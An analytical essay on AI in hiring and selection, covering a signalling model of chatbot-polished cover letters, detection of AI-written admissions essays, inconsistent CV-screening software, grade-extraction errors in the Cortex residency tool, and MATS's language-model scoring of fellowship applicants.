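Applicants answer an interviewer's questions on the spot, but they write cover letters and admissions essays at home, with whatever help they like. Signalling theory, which goes back to the economist Michael Spence's work in 1973, explains why these texts have still been worth reading. An action is informative about people when it is harder for some of them than for others. If a capable applicant can write a thoughtful letter in an evening and a weak applicant would need a week, most thoughtful letters will come from capable applicants. With a chatbot, both can produce one in a few minutes.

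*Screening AI-equipped applicants* cites several recent studies in which cover letters and customised applications lost value as evidence. Writing help does not always have this effect. The paper also cites Wiles and colleagues (2025), who found that an older kind of writing aid, which did not generate text, got more job seekers hired by making their résumés clearer. A clear résumé helps a reviewer see the skills an applicant has.

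### A model of cheap polish

The paper contributes a mathematical model of hiring based on its distinction between what employers observe and what they have to infer. Observable quality is a single number summarizing an applicant's credentials and work history, and latent quality is whatever else would make the applicant good at the job. Applicants can inflate their reports about latent quality, such as cover letters or take-home assignments.

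An applicant's manipulation ability, θ, is how easily they can inflate their report. Raising a report from its honest level x to a higher level r costs c((r − x)/θ), where c rises at an increasing rate. The job is worth 1 to the applicant, so nobody spends more than that. The employer announces a hiring rule, and applicants then choose their reports. The socially optimal rule maximises the value of the people hired minus applicants' total spending on inflating their reports.

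The model assumes that better credentials mean a better employee on average, and that higher latent quality never makes an employee worse. It also assumes that among people with the same credentials, manipulation ability is unrelated to latent quality. The paper's example is surgeons, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill at surgery. The last assumption is that differences in manipulation ability keep growing.

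Suppose a group of applicants have the same credentials, but half are strong and half are weak. An honest letter would score 2 points for a strong applicant and 1 for a weak one. Each applicant can add points by exaggerating, up to a personal limit beyond which the job isn't worth the effort. The employer hires everyone whose letter reaches a pass mark, set so that half of the strong applicants can reach it. The table shows the results when applicants' limits are spread evenly over different ranges.

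| How far applicants can stretch | Pass mark | Strong who pass | Weak who pass | Strong share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 points | 3 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0 to 10 points | 7 | 50% | 40% | 56% |
| 0 to 100 points | 52 | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| 100 to 102 points | 103 | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Letters become less useful for screening when applicants differ widely in how much they can inflate them, but not when everyone gets better at it equally. If nobody can inflate a letter by more than 2 points, the letters work well. If some people can add 100 points and others hardly any, the one point that separates strong from weak applicants makes almost no difference to who passes, and the employer might as well ignore the letters and hire in order of credentials. But if everyone can add about 100 points, the employer can raise the pass mark and sort applicants as well as before.

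The paper proves this for every possible hiring rule, including lotteries that give better letters better odds. Suppose two applicants have the same credentials, but the stronger one has latent quality x₁ and manipulation ability θ₁, while the weaker one has a lower x₂ and a higher θ₂. The stronger applicant's chance of being hired can exceed the weaker one's by at most c((x₁ − x₂)/(θ₂ − θ₁)). If the gap were any larger, the weaker applicant would gain by sending the same letter. As differences in manipulation ability grow, this limit falls to zero, and the best rule selects almost the same people as credentials alone would.

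An employer who ignores applicants' costs also ends up hiring almost the same people, but may keep demanding letters. The paper constructs an extreme case in which applicants spend nearly as much on their reports as the jobs are worth to them, and the employer hires exactly the people it would have hired without reports.

Letters still have a small use. If stretching limits run from 0 to 100, no weak applicant can reach a pass mark of 101.5, though only one strong applicant in 200 can. The paper therefore recommends that the employer hire people with high observable quality without a letter, and let some of those who would otherwise miss out qualify through a very demanding report.

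### When the result would not hold

The result could fail if people who are good at the job are also better at using AI, which seems likely for jobs that involve a lot of writing or AI use. A polished letter would then be evidence that the applicant is good at the job, even if a chatbot wrote it. The opposite is also possible. The paper mentions evidence that AI helps weaker writers most, and acknowledges that its assumption rules this out.

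If everyone uses the same few chatbots, manipulation ability might also become more equal, and the model would then no longer predict that letters become useless. Letters would probably lose value anyway, because above a certain quality, readers can't tell a very good one from a slightly better one. In the model, a report can always get better, so the employer can always raise the pass mark.

Even when the assumptions hold, the result describes a limit, and convergence to it can be very slow. In one of the paper's numerical examples, where the best manipulators are only twice as able as the worst, reports still help the employer find some people with high latent quality and weak credentials.

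The model treats work history as known, although applicants can inflate a résumé as easily as a cover letter. If employers stopped reading letters, applicants with little work history, some of them very able, would lose their chance to make a case for themselves.

The proof covers any rule that uses only credentials and reports, whether a person or software applies it. Without new evidence, such as a skill test by AI interview, a human reader can do better than software only by learning more from the letters, for instance by recognising which ones a chatbot wrote and giving those less weight.

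### Can admissions staff recognise AI text?

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Applicants to the programme write at least five short essays and sign a statement that they have had no prohibited help. Since 2023 the statement has explicitly ruled out generative AI.

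The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for stylistic patterns typical of AI text. They counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero labeled it that way with high confidence. GPTZero flagged 0.8% of applicants in the first three of the six years, before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, so those flags were almost certainly false alarms. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants (69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones).

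It seems, therefore, that most applicants in 2025 had signed a false statement. This is one claim in an application that software can check fairly well. With a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, the software would wrongly flag about four of every 500 applicants who wrote their own essays. A programme would need to hear from those four before rejecting them for cheating. The researchers could not measure how many AI-written essays GPTZero missed.

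Essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, mainly in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants' essays improved most. Yet applicants who used AI were less likely to be admitted. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each essay flagged for AI use was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission, before adjusting for other differences between applicants, which account for much of that gap. To adjust for them, Isley and colleagues trained one model to predict the number of flagged essays from about 400 other facts about each applicant, and another to predict admission from the same facts. They then tested whether applicants with more flagged essays than predicted were also admitted less often than predicted.

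Each flagged essay was associated with a penalty of 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 2.7. Applicants who used AI had 2.3 flagged essays on average, for a total penalty of about 3.5 points. AI-written essays were better on average, which hid part of the penalty. Comparing essays of similar quality raises it to 2.6 points per essay, or 6 in total. An unmeasured difference between the groups could still explain the result.

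The programme did not use detectors or look systematically for violations, so the penalty probably came from readers who thought they recognised AI text. To test how well readers could do this, Isley and colleagues gave five members of the admissions staff 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Four read all 100 and one read 60. They rated each essay on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI".

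Given one AI-written essay and one human-written essay, the staff would rate the AI-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time (an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance). GPTZero also classified as AI-written 68% of the essays that the staff thought probably were. One of the five staff members gave nearly every essay the same rating. The staff could recognise AI text better than chance but much less accurately than commercial detectors can, so a programme that wants to enforce a ban has no reason to rely on its readers' instincts.

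The staff also rated the quality of each essay, again on a six-point scale. For each additional point of suspicion, the quality rating was about 0.11 points lower, after adjusting for the essay's measured quality, the applicant's academic record and other factors. Whether GPTZero classed the essay as AI-written made no detectable difference to the rating. The staff may have been reacting to faults that the quality measure missed. But if they were reacting to the suspicion itself, they would mark down an applicant who naturally writes like a chatbot as much as one who used a chatbot.

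Neither the detector nor the staff were checking whether the essays were true. An applicant can use a chatbot to describe a project they really led, and can write a false account without any help. If a programme bans AI, detecting its use shows that the applicant broke a rule, which may be a good reason to trust the rest of the application less. If the programme allows AI, detecting its use shows very little about the applicant. The same is true of fellowship applications.

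The programme overhauled its admissions process in the 2025 cycle after seeing the results. Isley and colleagues do not describe the new process. They left that year's admissions decisions out of their analysis because their findings might have influenced those decisions.

### The same CV with different scores

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of two commercial screening systems that gave the same CV a different mark each time it arrived under a new application number. Human readers do not usually do this. The campaign group signed up for free trials of the systems, Manatal and Talenteria, as an employer, and created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two of its staff acted as the candidates.

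Each candidate had two CVs about the same real person, one plain and one written by ChatGPT. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the candidates sent the plain CV once to each of the ten listings for their role, then ten times to a single listing. They also sent the ChatGPT CV once to each of the ten listings. With two roles, this made 60 applications on each platform in the main round of tests.

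On Talenteria, the same plain CV for the legal job scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's plain CV scored from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent with plain CVs, giving eight of the ten technologist applications the same score, 28%, but it gave identical copies of the technologist's ChatGPT CV scores of 55% and 78%.

In a second round on Talenteria, Privacy International set a pass mark of 6, and two of the ten identical legal applications scored below it. The software also applied the mark inconsistently. All ten technologist applications scored under 6, but it rejected only two of them. Both had scored 2.83, as had others that it did not reject.

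An employer could reduce this randomness by having the software score each CV several times and averaging the results. People are inconsistent too. In the federal pilots, pairs of experts disagreed on 20% to 27% of résumés. But an employer who sees a single score of 5.5 can't tell that another run might have produced a 7.

The ChatGPT CVs also scored higher than the plain ones, which averaging would not fix. On Talenteria, the technologist's ChatGPT CV never scored below 4.4, while the plain one never scored above 3.3. Yet the ChatGPT CV's education section had a placeholder asking for a degree, subject and institution where the plain CV gave real ones. The ChatGPT CVs also didn't name employers or universities, so a reviewer would have had nobody to contact to verify the candidate's history.

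A recruiter who read that CV would surely have noticed the placeholder, though a better model might catch it as well.

The tests do not show that the software prefers AI writing as such. The candidates wrote "bare-bones" CVs with only their education and work experience, while ChatGPT received the whole job advertisement and used its wording. A person who tailored a CV to the advertisement by hand might have gained just as much. Talenteria makes this point in its reply, *Annex A* (2026), saying that a CV with more of the advertisement's terms may look like a closer match. The company also says that the trial used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation, that it has since moved to the GPT-5 family, and that recruiters can now override the match score. Manatal did not reply.

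Two people, two jobs and two free trials are also too few to show how common these faults are. But the comparison is useful because both CVs described the same person. The wording alone gave candidates a large advantage on software that employers could buy.

### Rejecting real people as fakes

Employers have good reasons to be suspicious. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) describes how a newsroom that advertised a single remote job received AI-written applications and attracted an impersonator. Daniel Chait, chief executive of the hiring software firm Greenhouse, told Fortune (2026) that applicants can spend about $20 on a tool that automatically applies to jobs on Greenhouse. The average job there attracts around 254 applicants, and Chait said many of the applications look the same.

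Greenhouse also surveyed employers, and 89% of its 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*). *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) appears to describe the same survey and gives a total of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries.

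The 89% is a share of employers, not an error rate, so an employer who wrongly rejected one person in a thousand would count the same as one who wrongly rejected half. Employers rarely learn what became of the people they turned away, so many of these answers must be guesses. The question also groups real people who used a chatbot with invented applicants, though only the invented ones are fake.

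The essay experiment better shows how often suspicion is wrong. Its figures imply that the staff suspected about 70% of the AI-written essays and a third of the human ones. That is tolerable when half of the essays are AI-written. But if only ten in a hundred were, the staff would suspect seven of those ten and thirty of the other ninety, so about four in five of the people they suspected would have written their own essays. A recruiter who rejects applications on suspicion may often be rejecting people wrongly without ever finding out.

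Suspicion that applications are written with AI also creates work for applicants. *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) reports that young job seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI. This rewriting gives employers no new information about an applicant's ability.

According to Kitson, 90% of the UK and Irish employers had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, and nearly half had added another human interview. An extra interview can expose an impostor, but it comes too late for a real candidate whom a recruiter has already rejected on paper. Chait says that only five in a hundred applications reach an interview and that "adding more human interviews can't close that gap." He proposes offering every applicant an interview with a voice AI.

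Greenhouse sells voice AI interviews, so it profits if employers accept its account of the problem and its solution. Chait is still right that recruiters cannot talk to 254 people for every job. The survey's evidence that applicants would welcome AI interviews is weaker. Only 8% of job seekers in the UK and Ireland said they would refuse one outright, but when micro1 invited real applicants to an AI interview, three-quarters never completed it.

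## Medical school grades and the Cortex screening tool

An applicant can use a chatbot to improve a cover letter but not a transcript, because US medical schools send transcripts out themselves. A hospital can therefore be nearly certain that the grades it sees are the ones the school gave, but much less certain what they show about the student.

Medical graduates apply for residencies, the hospital jobs in which they train as specialists, usually through the Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS). The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) runs this service. Each application includes a transcript and a Medical Student Performance Evaluation, a long letter from the medical school about the student's record. Residency programmes look especially closely at grades from core clerkships, which are supervised placements in fields such as surgery and paediatrics.

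These grades have mattered more since 2022, when the first part of the national licensing exam became pass/fail and programmes lost a score they could compare across schools. The opinion article *Why tiered clerkship grading fails medical students today* (KevinMD, 2026) argues that programmes now rely on clerkship grades to tell applicants apart, although it is doubtful that the distinctions between grades are valid.

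### What an honors grade is worth

Cortex is a program that presents applications to reviewers and tries to make grades from different schools comparable. Its maker, Thalamus, reports in *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) that medical schools use more than 40 grading scales. The average school gives honors to 30% to 40% of students in a core clerkship. Among schools that award honors, the share ranges from 5% to 99.9%.

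Independent evidence also shows that transcripts vary widely. *Variation in transcript reports among residency applicants* examined transcripts that one anaesthesiology programme received from 156 medical schools in 2021–22. Several schools used their own grading systems, and many of those schools provided no key.

One way to compare honors grades is the mid-rank percentile, which is the share of students with a lower grade plus half the share with the same grade. The table illustrates this using the shares above, with 35% for the average school.

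| Share given honors | Share with a lower grade | Half the share with honors | Percentile for honors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 2.5% | 97.5 |
| 35% | 65% | 17.5% | 82.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 49.95% | about 50 |

An honors grade therefore means a student is near the top of the class at the strictest school, but it shows almost nothing at the most generous one.

Thalamus appears to use the same formula. *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025) gives the example of a course that 80% of students pass and 20% fail. A pass gets a percentile of 60 (20 plus half of 80) and a fail gets 10. But the document also defines the percentile as the share of students who "received the same grade or lower", which would give a pass 100 and a fail 20. Under that definition, honors would get 100 at every school where it is the top grade, and the percentile would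 hide the differences it is supposed to reveal. A reviewer who had read only that definition and saw a pass marked 60 would also conclude that 40% of the students did better, even though a pass was the highest grade.

Even with the right formula, a percentile of 50 is easy to misread. At the school where 99.9% get honors, the best student in the year and a mediocre one both get 50. So does every student at a pass/fail school where everyone passes. In these cases, a 50 isn't evidence that a student is average, because all or nearly all students get the same grade.

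### From a PDF to a percentile

To build the tool, Thalamus staff studied old transcripts by hand, starting with ten applications from each school. They settled on seven core clerkships. Over 99% of the schools in their sample had internal medicine, surgery, obstetrics and gynaecology, paediatrics and psychiatry, while 86% had family medicine and 57% had neurology.

When a new transcript arrives, Cortex first extracts the text. It can copy this directly from some PDFs. Others are scanned images, and for these a language model does the optical character recognition (OCR), which means turning a picture of text into text. An OpenAI model then picks out the course names and grades, and matches the courses to the seven clerkships. (The methodology calls the newest model GPT-5o-mini. OpenAI had no model of that name, and the later update lists GPT-5-mini.)

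The matching can mislead reviewers. Some schools give a single grade for a cluster of clerkships, such as neurology, psychiatry and family medicine. Cortex copies that grade to each clerkship, so a reviewer may see three honors grades where the school awarded one. For schools that divide internal medicine into two courses, Cortex shows both grades but no percentile.

Next, Cortex compares each grade with those of other students from the same school who applied through ERAS. Where the transcript allows, it compares only students who took the clerkship in the same term. Two students with the same grade in the same clerkship at the same school can therefore have different percentiles. Suppose two of ten students get honors in surgery in autumn, and six of ten do in spring. An honors grade would be at the 90th percentile in autumn and the 70th in spring.

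That correction is sensible if the spring examiners were more generous, but it penalises the spring students if they were simply better. According to Thalamus, schools usually assign students to terms at random, so large groups should be about equally strong, but ten students are too few for this to be reliable. One more honors grade in the autumn group would lower the percentile for honors there from 90 to 85. Thalamus requires at least ten grades before it shows a percentile, but this minimum seems to apply to a school's whole academic year, so the group from a single term could be even smaller.

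The reviewer sees the grade, the percentile and a bar chart of the grades at that school. If Cortex cannot read the grade reliably, it is supposed to link to the transcript instead so a person can read it.

Programmes cannot use these grades to sort, filter or automatically reject applicants. *AI Transforms Otolaryngology* (Ahmed, Krane and colleagues, 2026) describes Cortex as mainly a way of organising information. Reviewers score applicants on scorecards that each programme designs, and the software adds up the scores but does not produce a ranked list or make a final decision. A wrong grade can therefore lose someone an interview only if a person believes it. The free trial of Talenteria lacked this safeguard and rejected two of ten identical CVs on its own.

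### Wrong grades in autumn 2025

In July 2025, the AAMC made Cortex free to every programme that uses ERAS. GradPilot, a company that sells feedback on application essays, reports in its guide *Medical Schools Using AI to Screen Applicants* that roughly 1,500 programmes, about 30%, used Cortex in its first cycle. Many had never used the software before, and many skipped the training that Thalamus used to give paying customers.

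The season opened on 24 September. On 6 October, Thalamus acknowledged in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025) that Cortex had shown reviewers some wrong grades. The original transcripts were correct, and reviewers could open them in Cortex throughout.

Applicants were alarmed, and one of them, posting on the forum Hacker News as medicalthrow, warned others about using language models to extract information from PDFs. According to the post, *GPT-5o-mini hallucinates medical residency applicant grades*, programmes had found discrepancies, often invented fails, and Thalamus was keeping the tool running anyway. The account is anonymous and second-hand, so it cannot establish how common false fails were. But even a few would matter a great deal to the applicants affected, because a fail in a core clerkship is about the worst thing a transcript can contain.

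Ten days later, Thalamus blamed text recognition, saying the software had misread some transcripts because they were poorly scanned or tilted. The company denied that the cause was "AI hallucination."

The two explanations, misreading and invention, are hard to separate because a language model reads the scanned transcripts. According to the tool's own methodology, such a model may "fabricate structure from ambiguous transcript data". Given a blurred letter, older OCR software may produce gibberish that a reviewer will notice, while a language model is more likely to produce a grade that looks right. Without the affected scans and outputs, nobody outside the company can tell which errors were misreadings and which were inventions.

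Public descriptions of the tool don't help much. The AAMC describes the grade extraction as OCR. In June 2026, Thalamus listed grade normalisation among its uses of AI, but the same page listed Cortex as having no AI features in use.

The company hid each disputed grade until it had confirmed or corrected it. It also ran the affected transcripts through three OpenAI models and compared the results, and sped up work on software that reads grades from the performance evaluation as well as the transcript. Cortex now shows whichever of the two readings proved more accurate. It also labels the grades more clearly as extracted by software, and programmes can hide them.

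Reading a second document is probably a more valuable check than having three models read the same transcript. The models may well misread a smudge in the same way, especially if they come from one developer. A performance evaluation is a separate file from the same school, so a bad scan of the transcript doesn't affect it.

### What the accuracy figures leave open

Thalamus says that Cortex is now over 99.3% accurate, based on tests against about 20,000 grades. The company measures both how often the displayed grades are correct and how many of the grades on a transcript the software finds, but it does not specify how the 99.3% combines the two. The distinction matters because reviewers will check the transcript when a grade is missing but may not notice when one is wrong.

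Suppose 0.7% of displayed grades are wrong and a programme has 1,000 applicants with seven grades each. Reviewers would see 49 wrong grades. These could affect as few as 7 applicants, if each bad scan spoiled all seven of an applicant's grades, or as many as 49, if no applicant had more than one wrong grade. A 0.7% error rate is low for software, but it would still affect a lot of applicants for one programme.

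In its defence, the company also cites 10 reported errors among more than 4,000 customer inquiries. This is not an error rate, since most of those customers were presumably asking about something else. Applicants could not see the extracted grades, so only people who compared them with the originals could report errors.

Thalamus adds that in every reported case the reviewers had identified the right grade from the official documents. But a reviewer who believed a wrong grade had no reason to report it. The company says reviewers also identified the right grade in the cases its own checks found. That would be better evidence, but its update gives no count of those cases. Its statement that no current evidence shows an effect on interviews offers little reassurance, because it dates from mid-October, when about 10% of programmes had evaluated and selected applicants with Cortex.

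GradPilot also mentions a peer-reviewed audit in the medical journal *The Laryngoscope* that found persistent errors in the grades. GradPilot gives no title, authors or error rate for the audit, so the reference adds little evidence. Ahmed and colleagues report that most AI systems for residency selection have had no external validation. The company's own figures remain the main evidence on Cortex.

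The defence also depends on reviewers opening the transcript, which is the work Cortex was supposed to save them. In the 2024 version of its methodology, Thalamus listed "Analysis of grades without manual review of a transcript" as a key feature. In the 2025 version, it dropped that line and advised programmes to check critical details against the original when uncertain. Yet in August 2026, Thalamus still promised on its product page, *Cortex Application Screening*, to spare faculty from searching or translating difficult transcripts. The page also advertised accuracy of over 95%, which would allow about seven times as many errors as 99.3%, though the figure may cover more than grades.

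Spending one minute on each of a thousand transcripts would take about 17 hours. A reviewer who opens only those that look odd will probably catch a false fail in an otherwise excellent record, but is much less likely to question a high pass that should have been honors.

### Letting applicants check their own grades

Applicants could find many of these errors in seconds, because they know their own grades and would have only seven to read. They also have a strong incentive to check. They could not use the opportunity to cheat, because the official transcript would settle any dispute.

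In October 2025, Thalamus promised a portal where applicants and schools could view and confirm the grades Cortex displays. The company planned to open it for the 2027 ERAS season, which it said would begin in July 2026.

There is no public sign that the portal opened. AAMC's *What You Need to Know About the 2027 ERAS® Application Season* describes a preview of how programmes may see an applicant's publications and other scholarly work, but nothing similar for grades. On 14 August, Thalamus (2026) presented training slides to radiology coordinators that covered the new applicant dashboard in detail but did not include a grade check. The portal may have opened without being mentioned in either source, but applicants would have had trouble finding out about it. Meanwhile, the AAMC continued to offer Cortex free to programmes for the 2027 season.

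Other promised safeguards have also been slow to arrive. The company announced an advisory board of students, schools and programmes in October 2025 and was still building an AI ethics board in June 2026.

During the 2025 season, applicants had to rely on other people to find the errors. Thalamus did not email them about the problem, because it feared causing unnecessary panic. It also advised them not to contact programmes about their transcripts. It later apologised to those who would have wanted wider notice, and held a webinar for 190 medical school representatives.

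A portal would also miss some errors, because an applicant whose pass appears as honors has little reason to report it. Schools would need to check the grades too. Thalamus has also proposed having schools send grades directly, which would avoid the problem by removing the need to read a scan. If a reviewer has already turned someone down because of a false fail, correcting the grade later does not reopen the decision. A portal that the company chooses to offer is also weaker than a legal right to contest the result.

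### Misread grades and misjudged grades

If Cortex shows a pass where the transcript lists honors, anyone can correct the error by checking the transcript, even without knowing the school. Better software can remove most such errors. But a reviewer who reads "honors" correctly can still misjudge what it means, and rereading the transcript won't fix that.

Percentiles fall between the two. They correct for how freely a school gives honors, but they depend on other students' grades, which a reviewer cannot check from one applicant's file. In a group of ten where three students get honors and seven pass, honors is worth 85 and a pass 35. If Cortex misreads one honors as a pass, that student drops to 40, the other two honors students rise to 90, and the seven who passed rise to 40. A reviewer can correct the misread grade from that student's transcript, but nothing in the other nine transcripts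 would show that those students' percentiles are wrong.

Some performance evaluations include the school's own chart of grades, which can differ from Thalamus's figures without either being wrong. Thalamus counts only students who applied through ERAS that year, while a school may also include those who took time out for research, applied through another service or did not apply at all. Some programmes in 2025 mistook such differences for errors.

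A percentile also leaves out how strong the class is. Under the mid-rank formula, the average percentile in any group is 50. In the example from the methodology, 80% of students get a percentile of 60 and 20% get a percentile of 10, which averages 50. A school with outstanding students and a school with weak ones have the same average, because each student is compared only with classmates.

A student in the middle of the class at one school might be in the top fifth at another. If the first school gives everyone a pass and the second gives honors to its top fifth, that student would get 50 at the first and 90 at the second. Reading both transcripts perfectly would not reduce this gap.

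Most applicants take a later part of the licensing exam that still gives a numerical score, and a school's average score would provide some evidence, beyond the transcript, of how strong its students are. But an exam that tests medical knowledge may miss what clerkship grades are partly meant to capture, such as how well a student examines a patient or works with nurses.

Schools also base grades on different things. One may give a lot of weight to a written exam at the end of the clerkship, while another may rely mostly on supervisors' ratings. Even within a school, students train in different hospitals under different doctors. A programme that needs residents who work well on a busy ward would want to know whether an applicant earned honors mainly through ward work or the exam, but it can't tell that from a percentile of 82.5.

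A programme director who has trained several graduates of a medical school will have some idea of what its honors grades predict. But no director knows hundreds of schools this well, and software can keep track of their honors rates far better than a person can. Thalamus also warns that when grades are hard to compare, reviewers may rely on letters from schools and doctors they know. This puts graduates of newer and less famous schools at a disadvantage, even if what the reviewer knows about the famous ones is accurate.

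The software helps least with graduates of foreign medical schools. Their transcripts are more likely to be handwritten, badly scanned or translated, and their schools' grading systems vary even more. Many graduated years before applying, so the data include few of their classmates, and Cortex often has too few grades to calculate a percentile. The reviewer then gets a link to the transcript and, if nobody at the programme knows the school, would have to ask the school or someone who trained there what its grades mean.

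## Language models as first readers of fellowship applications

Cortex copies grades from a transcript and leaves the scoring to reviewers. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, gave software a much larger role in choosing its summer 2026 cohort of about 120 fellows. A language model read the applications first, and its scores largely determined which applicants the fellowship's research groups would see.

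MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 1,991 of 2,203 applicants passed the model's initial screen. The model then scored their materials against rubrics. About 600 advanced on these scores, and 804 in all reached the third stage, where applicants choose research groups and each group ranks the people it wants. Of these, 189 were ranked by at least one group; 126 got offers and 63 joined a waiting list.

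The website that carries this analysis was generated on 10 May 2026 and names no author or publisher, but MATS almost certainly produced it. The site draws on private records such as mentors' ratings of past fellows, and according to one page, "Sanyu" re-ran part of the scoring on old applications. MATS's staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar* describes a program manager who runs the application process. The site's notes refer to a file called CLAUDE.md, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI agent probably did much of the analysis. Some of the written conclusions contradict the tables beside them, and in those cases the tables are probably more reliable. The site also gives two different totals, 804 and 1,059, for the people who reached the research groups.

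### How the score works

Most applicants (1,683) chose the empirical track. Their score, from 0 to 4, is a weighted average of research skills (50%), technical skills (35%) and soft skills (15%). The technical part is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). The research part keeps its full value if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the groups they chose, 85% if it is adjacent and 60% if it is distant.

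An applicant who scores 4 for research, 3 for each kind of engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills has a technical average of 2.8. The total is 3.43 if the applicant's experience is labeled directly relevant, and 2.63 if the same experience is labeled "distant".

MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* explains that the model also sorts the skills in a résumé into three levels. (10.0 is the summer 2026 cohort, and 9.0 is the one before it.) A skill is Familiar if the applicant has only come across it, Applied if the résumé has concrete evidence of use in a project or job, and Expert if there is deeper evidence, such as publications or leadership. Anyone can look up a publication, but the evidence of leadership will often be a line such as "I led the project". If the model accepts that line, it will rate the skill Expert even if the claim is false.

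The score predicts the groups' choices to some extent. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* (a "stream" is a research group) reports an AUC of 0.68 (0.5 is chance) among empirical applicants at the third stage. The AUC for all empirical applicants is 0.82, but this is inflated because groups had little chance to rank applicants whom the score had already screened out.

MATS (2026) recommends going further and using the score as a hard floor to remove everyone below roughly the 30th to 40th percentile of the third stage. It argues that groups almost never rank such people, but the table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts this. Groups ranked 11 of the 58 applicants in the lowest tenth, 4 of 59 in the next tenth and 17 of 56 in the one after that. A floor at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked people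 in the table, or about a quarter. The groups wanted these people, even if some of them may have reached the groups for reasons other than their score.

A single score also has to suit groups that want different things. According to MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematics was the best predictor of a ranking by interpretability groups, which study the inner workings of AI models, but it made almost no difference for groups that test models for dangerous capabilities.

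### What the 97.7% means

The model also gave each group recommendations on individual applicants, using a four-point scale from "strong advance" to "strong reject". Groups saw these recommendations but made their own rankings. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares the recommendations with the rankings. It counts each applicant-group pair separately because one person could apply to several groups. It covers 46 groups and excludes Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs a separate selection process.

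| Model's recommendation | Pairs | Group ranked the applicant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean reject | 801 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Strong reject | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 9,143 | 257 | 2.8% |

The model had recommended advancing 251 of the 257 rankings, or 97.7%. But it recommended advancing in 91% of all pairs, so the same number of recommendations made at random would have included about 234 of the 257.

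Only 3% of the 8,340 recommendations to advance ended in a ranking. The groups made just 257 rankings, so even a model with perfect foresight could not have exceeded 3.1% while recommending so many people. The 3% therefore reflects how many applicants the model recommended and is very weak evidence of how well it read their applications. The differences between the rows are more informative. A "strong advance" was nearly three times as likely to end in a ranking as a "lean advance", and about eight times as likely as a rejection.

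MATS calls the model's rejections "highly accurate" because only 6 of 803 ended in a ranking, compared with about 23 expected by chance. But four groups accounted for more than half of the rejections, seven groups had none, and all six missed rankings came from three groups. Jeff Alstott's group ranked a higher share of the applicants the model would have rejected (3 of 11) than of those it would have advanced (22 of 152).

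The groups could also see the model's advice, which may have influenced their decisions. A busy mentor may skip anyone marked "lean reject", and the model will then appear correct even if the applicant was strong. Alstott's group evidently didn't always follow the advice, but others may have. MATS could test this by hiding the recommendations from some groups in a later cycle.

The 97.7% also covers only people who reached the groups. The model's initial screen removed 212 applicants, and the scoring stage removed another 1,187. If the groups would have ranked 2% of these 1,399 people, the first two stages wrongly rejected 28, and the table would not show it. To measure that loss, somebody would have to read a sample of the rejected applications.

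### Routes around the score

Some applicants reached the groups despite scoring below the cutoff, and their cases partly show what the score missed. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* examines three of the routes they took.

| Group of applicants | What advanced them | Number | Ranked | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth on a coding test | Automated test | 14 | 5 (36%) | 2.55 |
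| Recommended for a particular group | Language model | 118 | 13 (11%) | 2.25 |
| Nanda's trainees who failed on the score | Probably Nanda's own process | 14 | 8 (57%) | 2.12 |
| "Lowest regular advances" | See below | 14 | 0 | 0.06 |
| All empirical applicants at the third stage | Mixed | 791 | 147 (19%) | 2.46 |

The coding-test route was automated, but it added evidence missing from the application because applicants had to write working code. MATS bases its conclusion that the route "added clear value" on an unsound comparison, in which groups ranked five of the 14 people who advanced through it and none of the 14 lowest who advanced by the regular route.

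Nobody could have advanced on a score of 0.06 out of 4. A zero most likely stands for a missing score. All 2,203 applicants have a score on file for the empirical track, including 520 who never chose that track. The 14 people in the comparison had probably also applied to another track, such as policy, and advanced through that one. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that MATS had already corrected this comparison once, after finding that it included people from the recommendation route. The corrected comparison still doesn't show how the coding-test group compares with people who only just passed on the score.

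The 14 applicants in the coding-test group had not scored badly either. Their average of 2.55 is well above the 1.78 of the applicants who stayed rejected and slightly above the average for everyone at the third stage, though that average is artificially low because it includes the apparent zeros and the people who came in by other routes. Only about the top third of empirical applicants advanced on the score, so these 14 were probably near misses. The site lists the pass mark as 0.00, which can't be right, so we can't tell how narrowly they missed.

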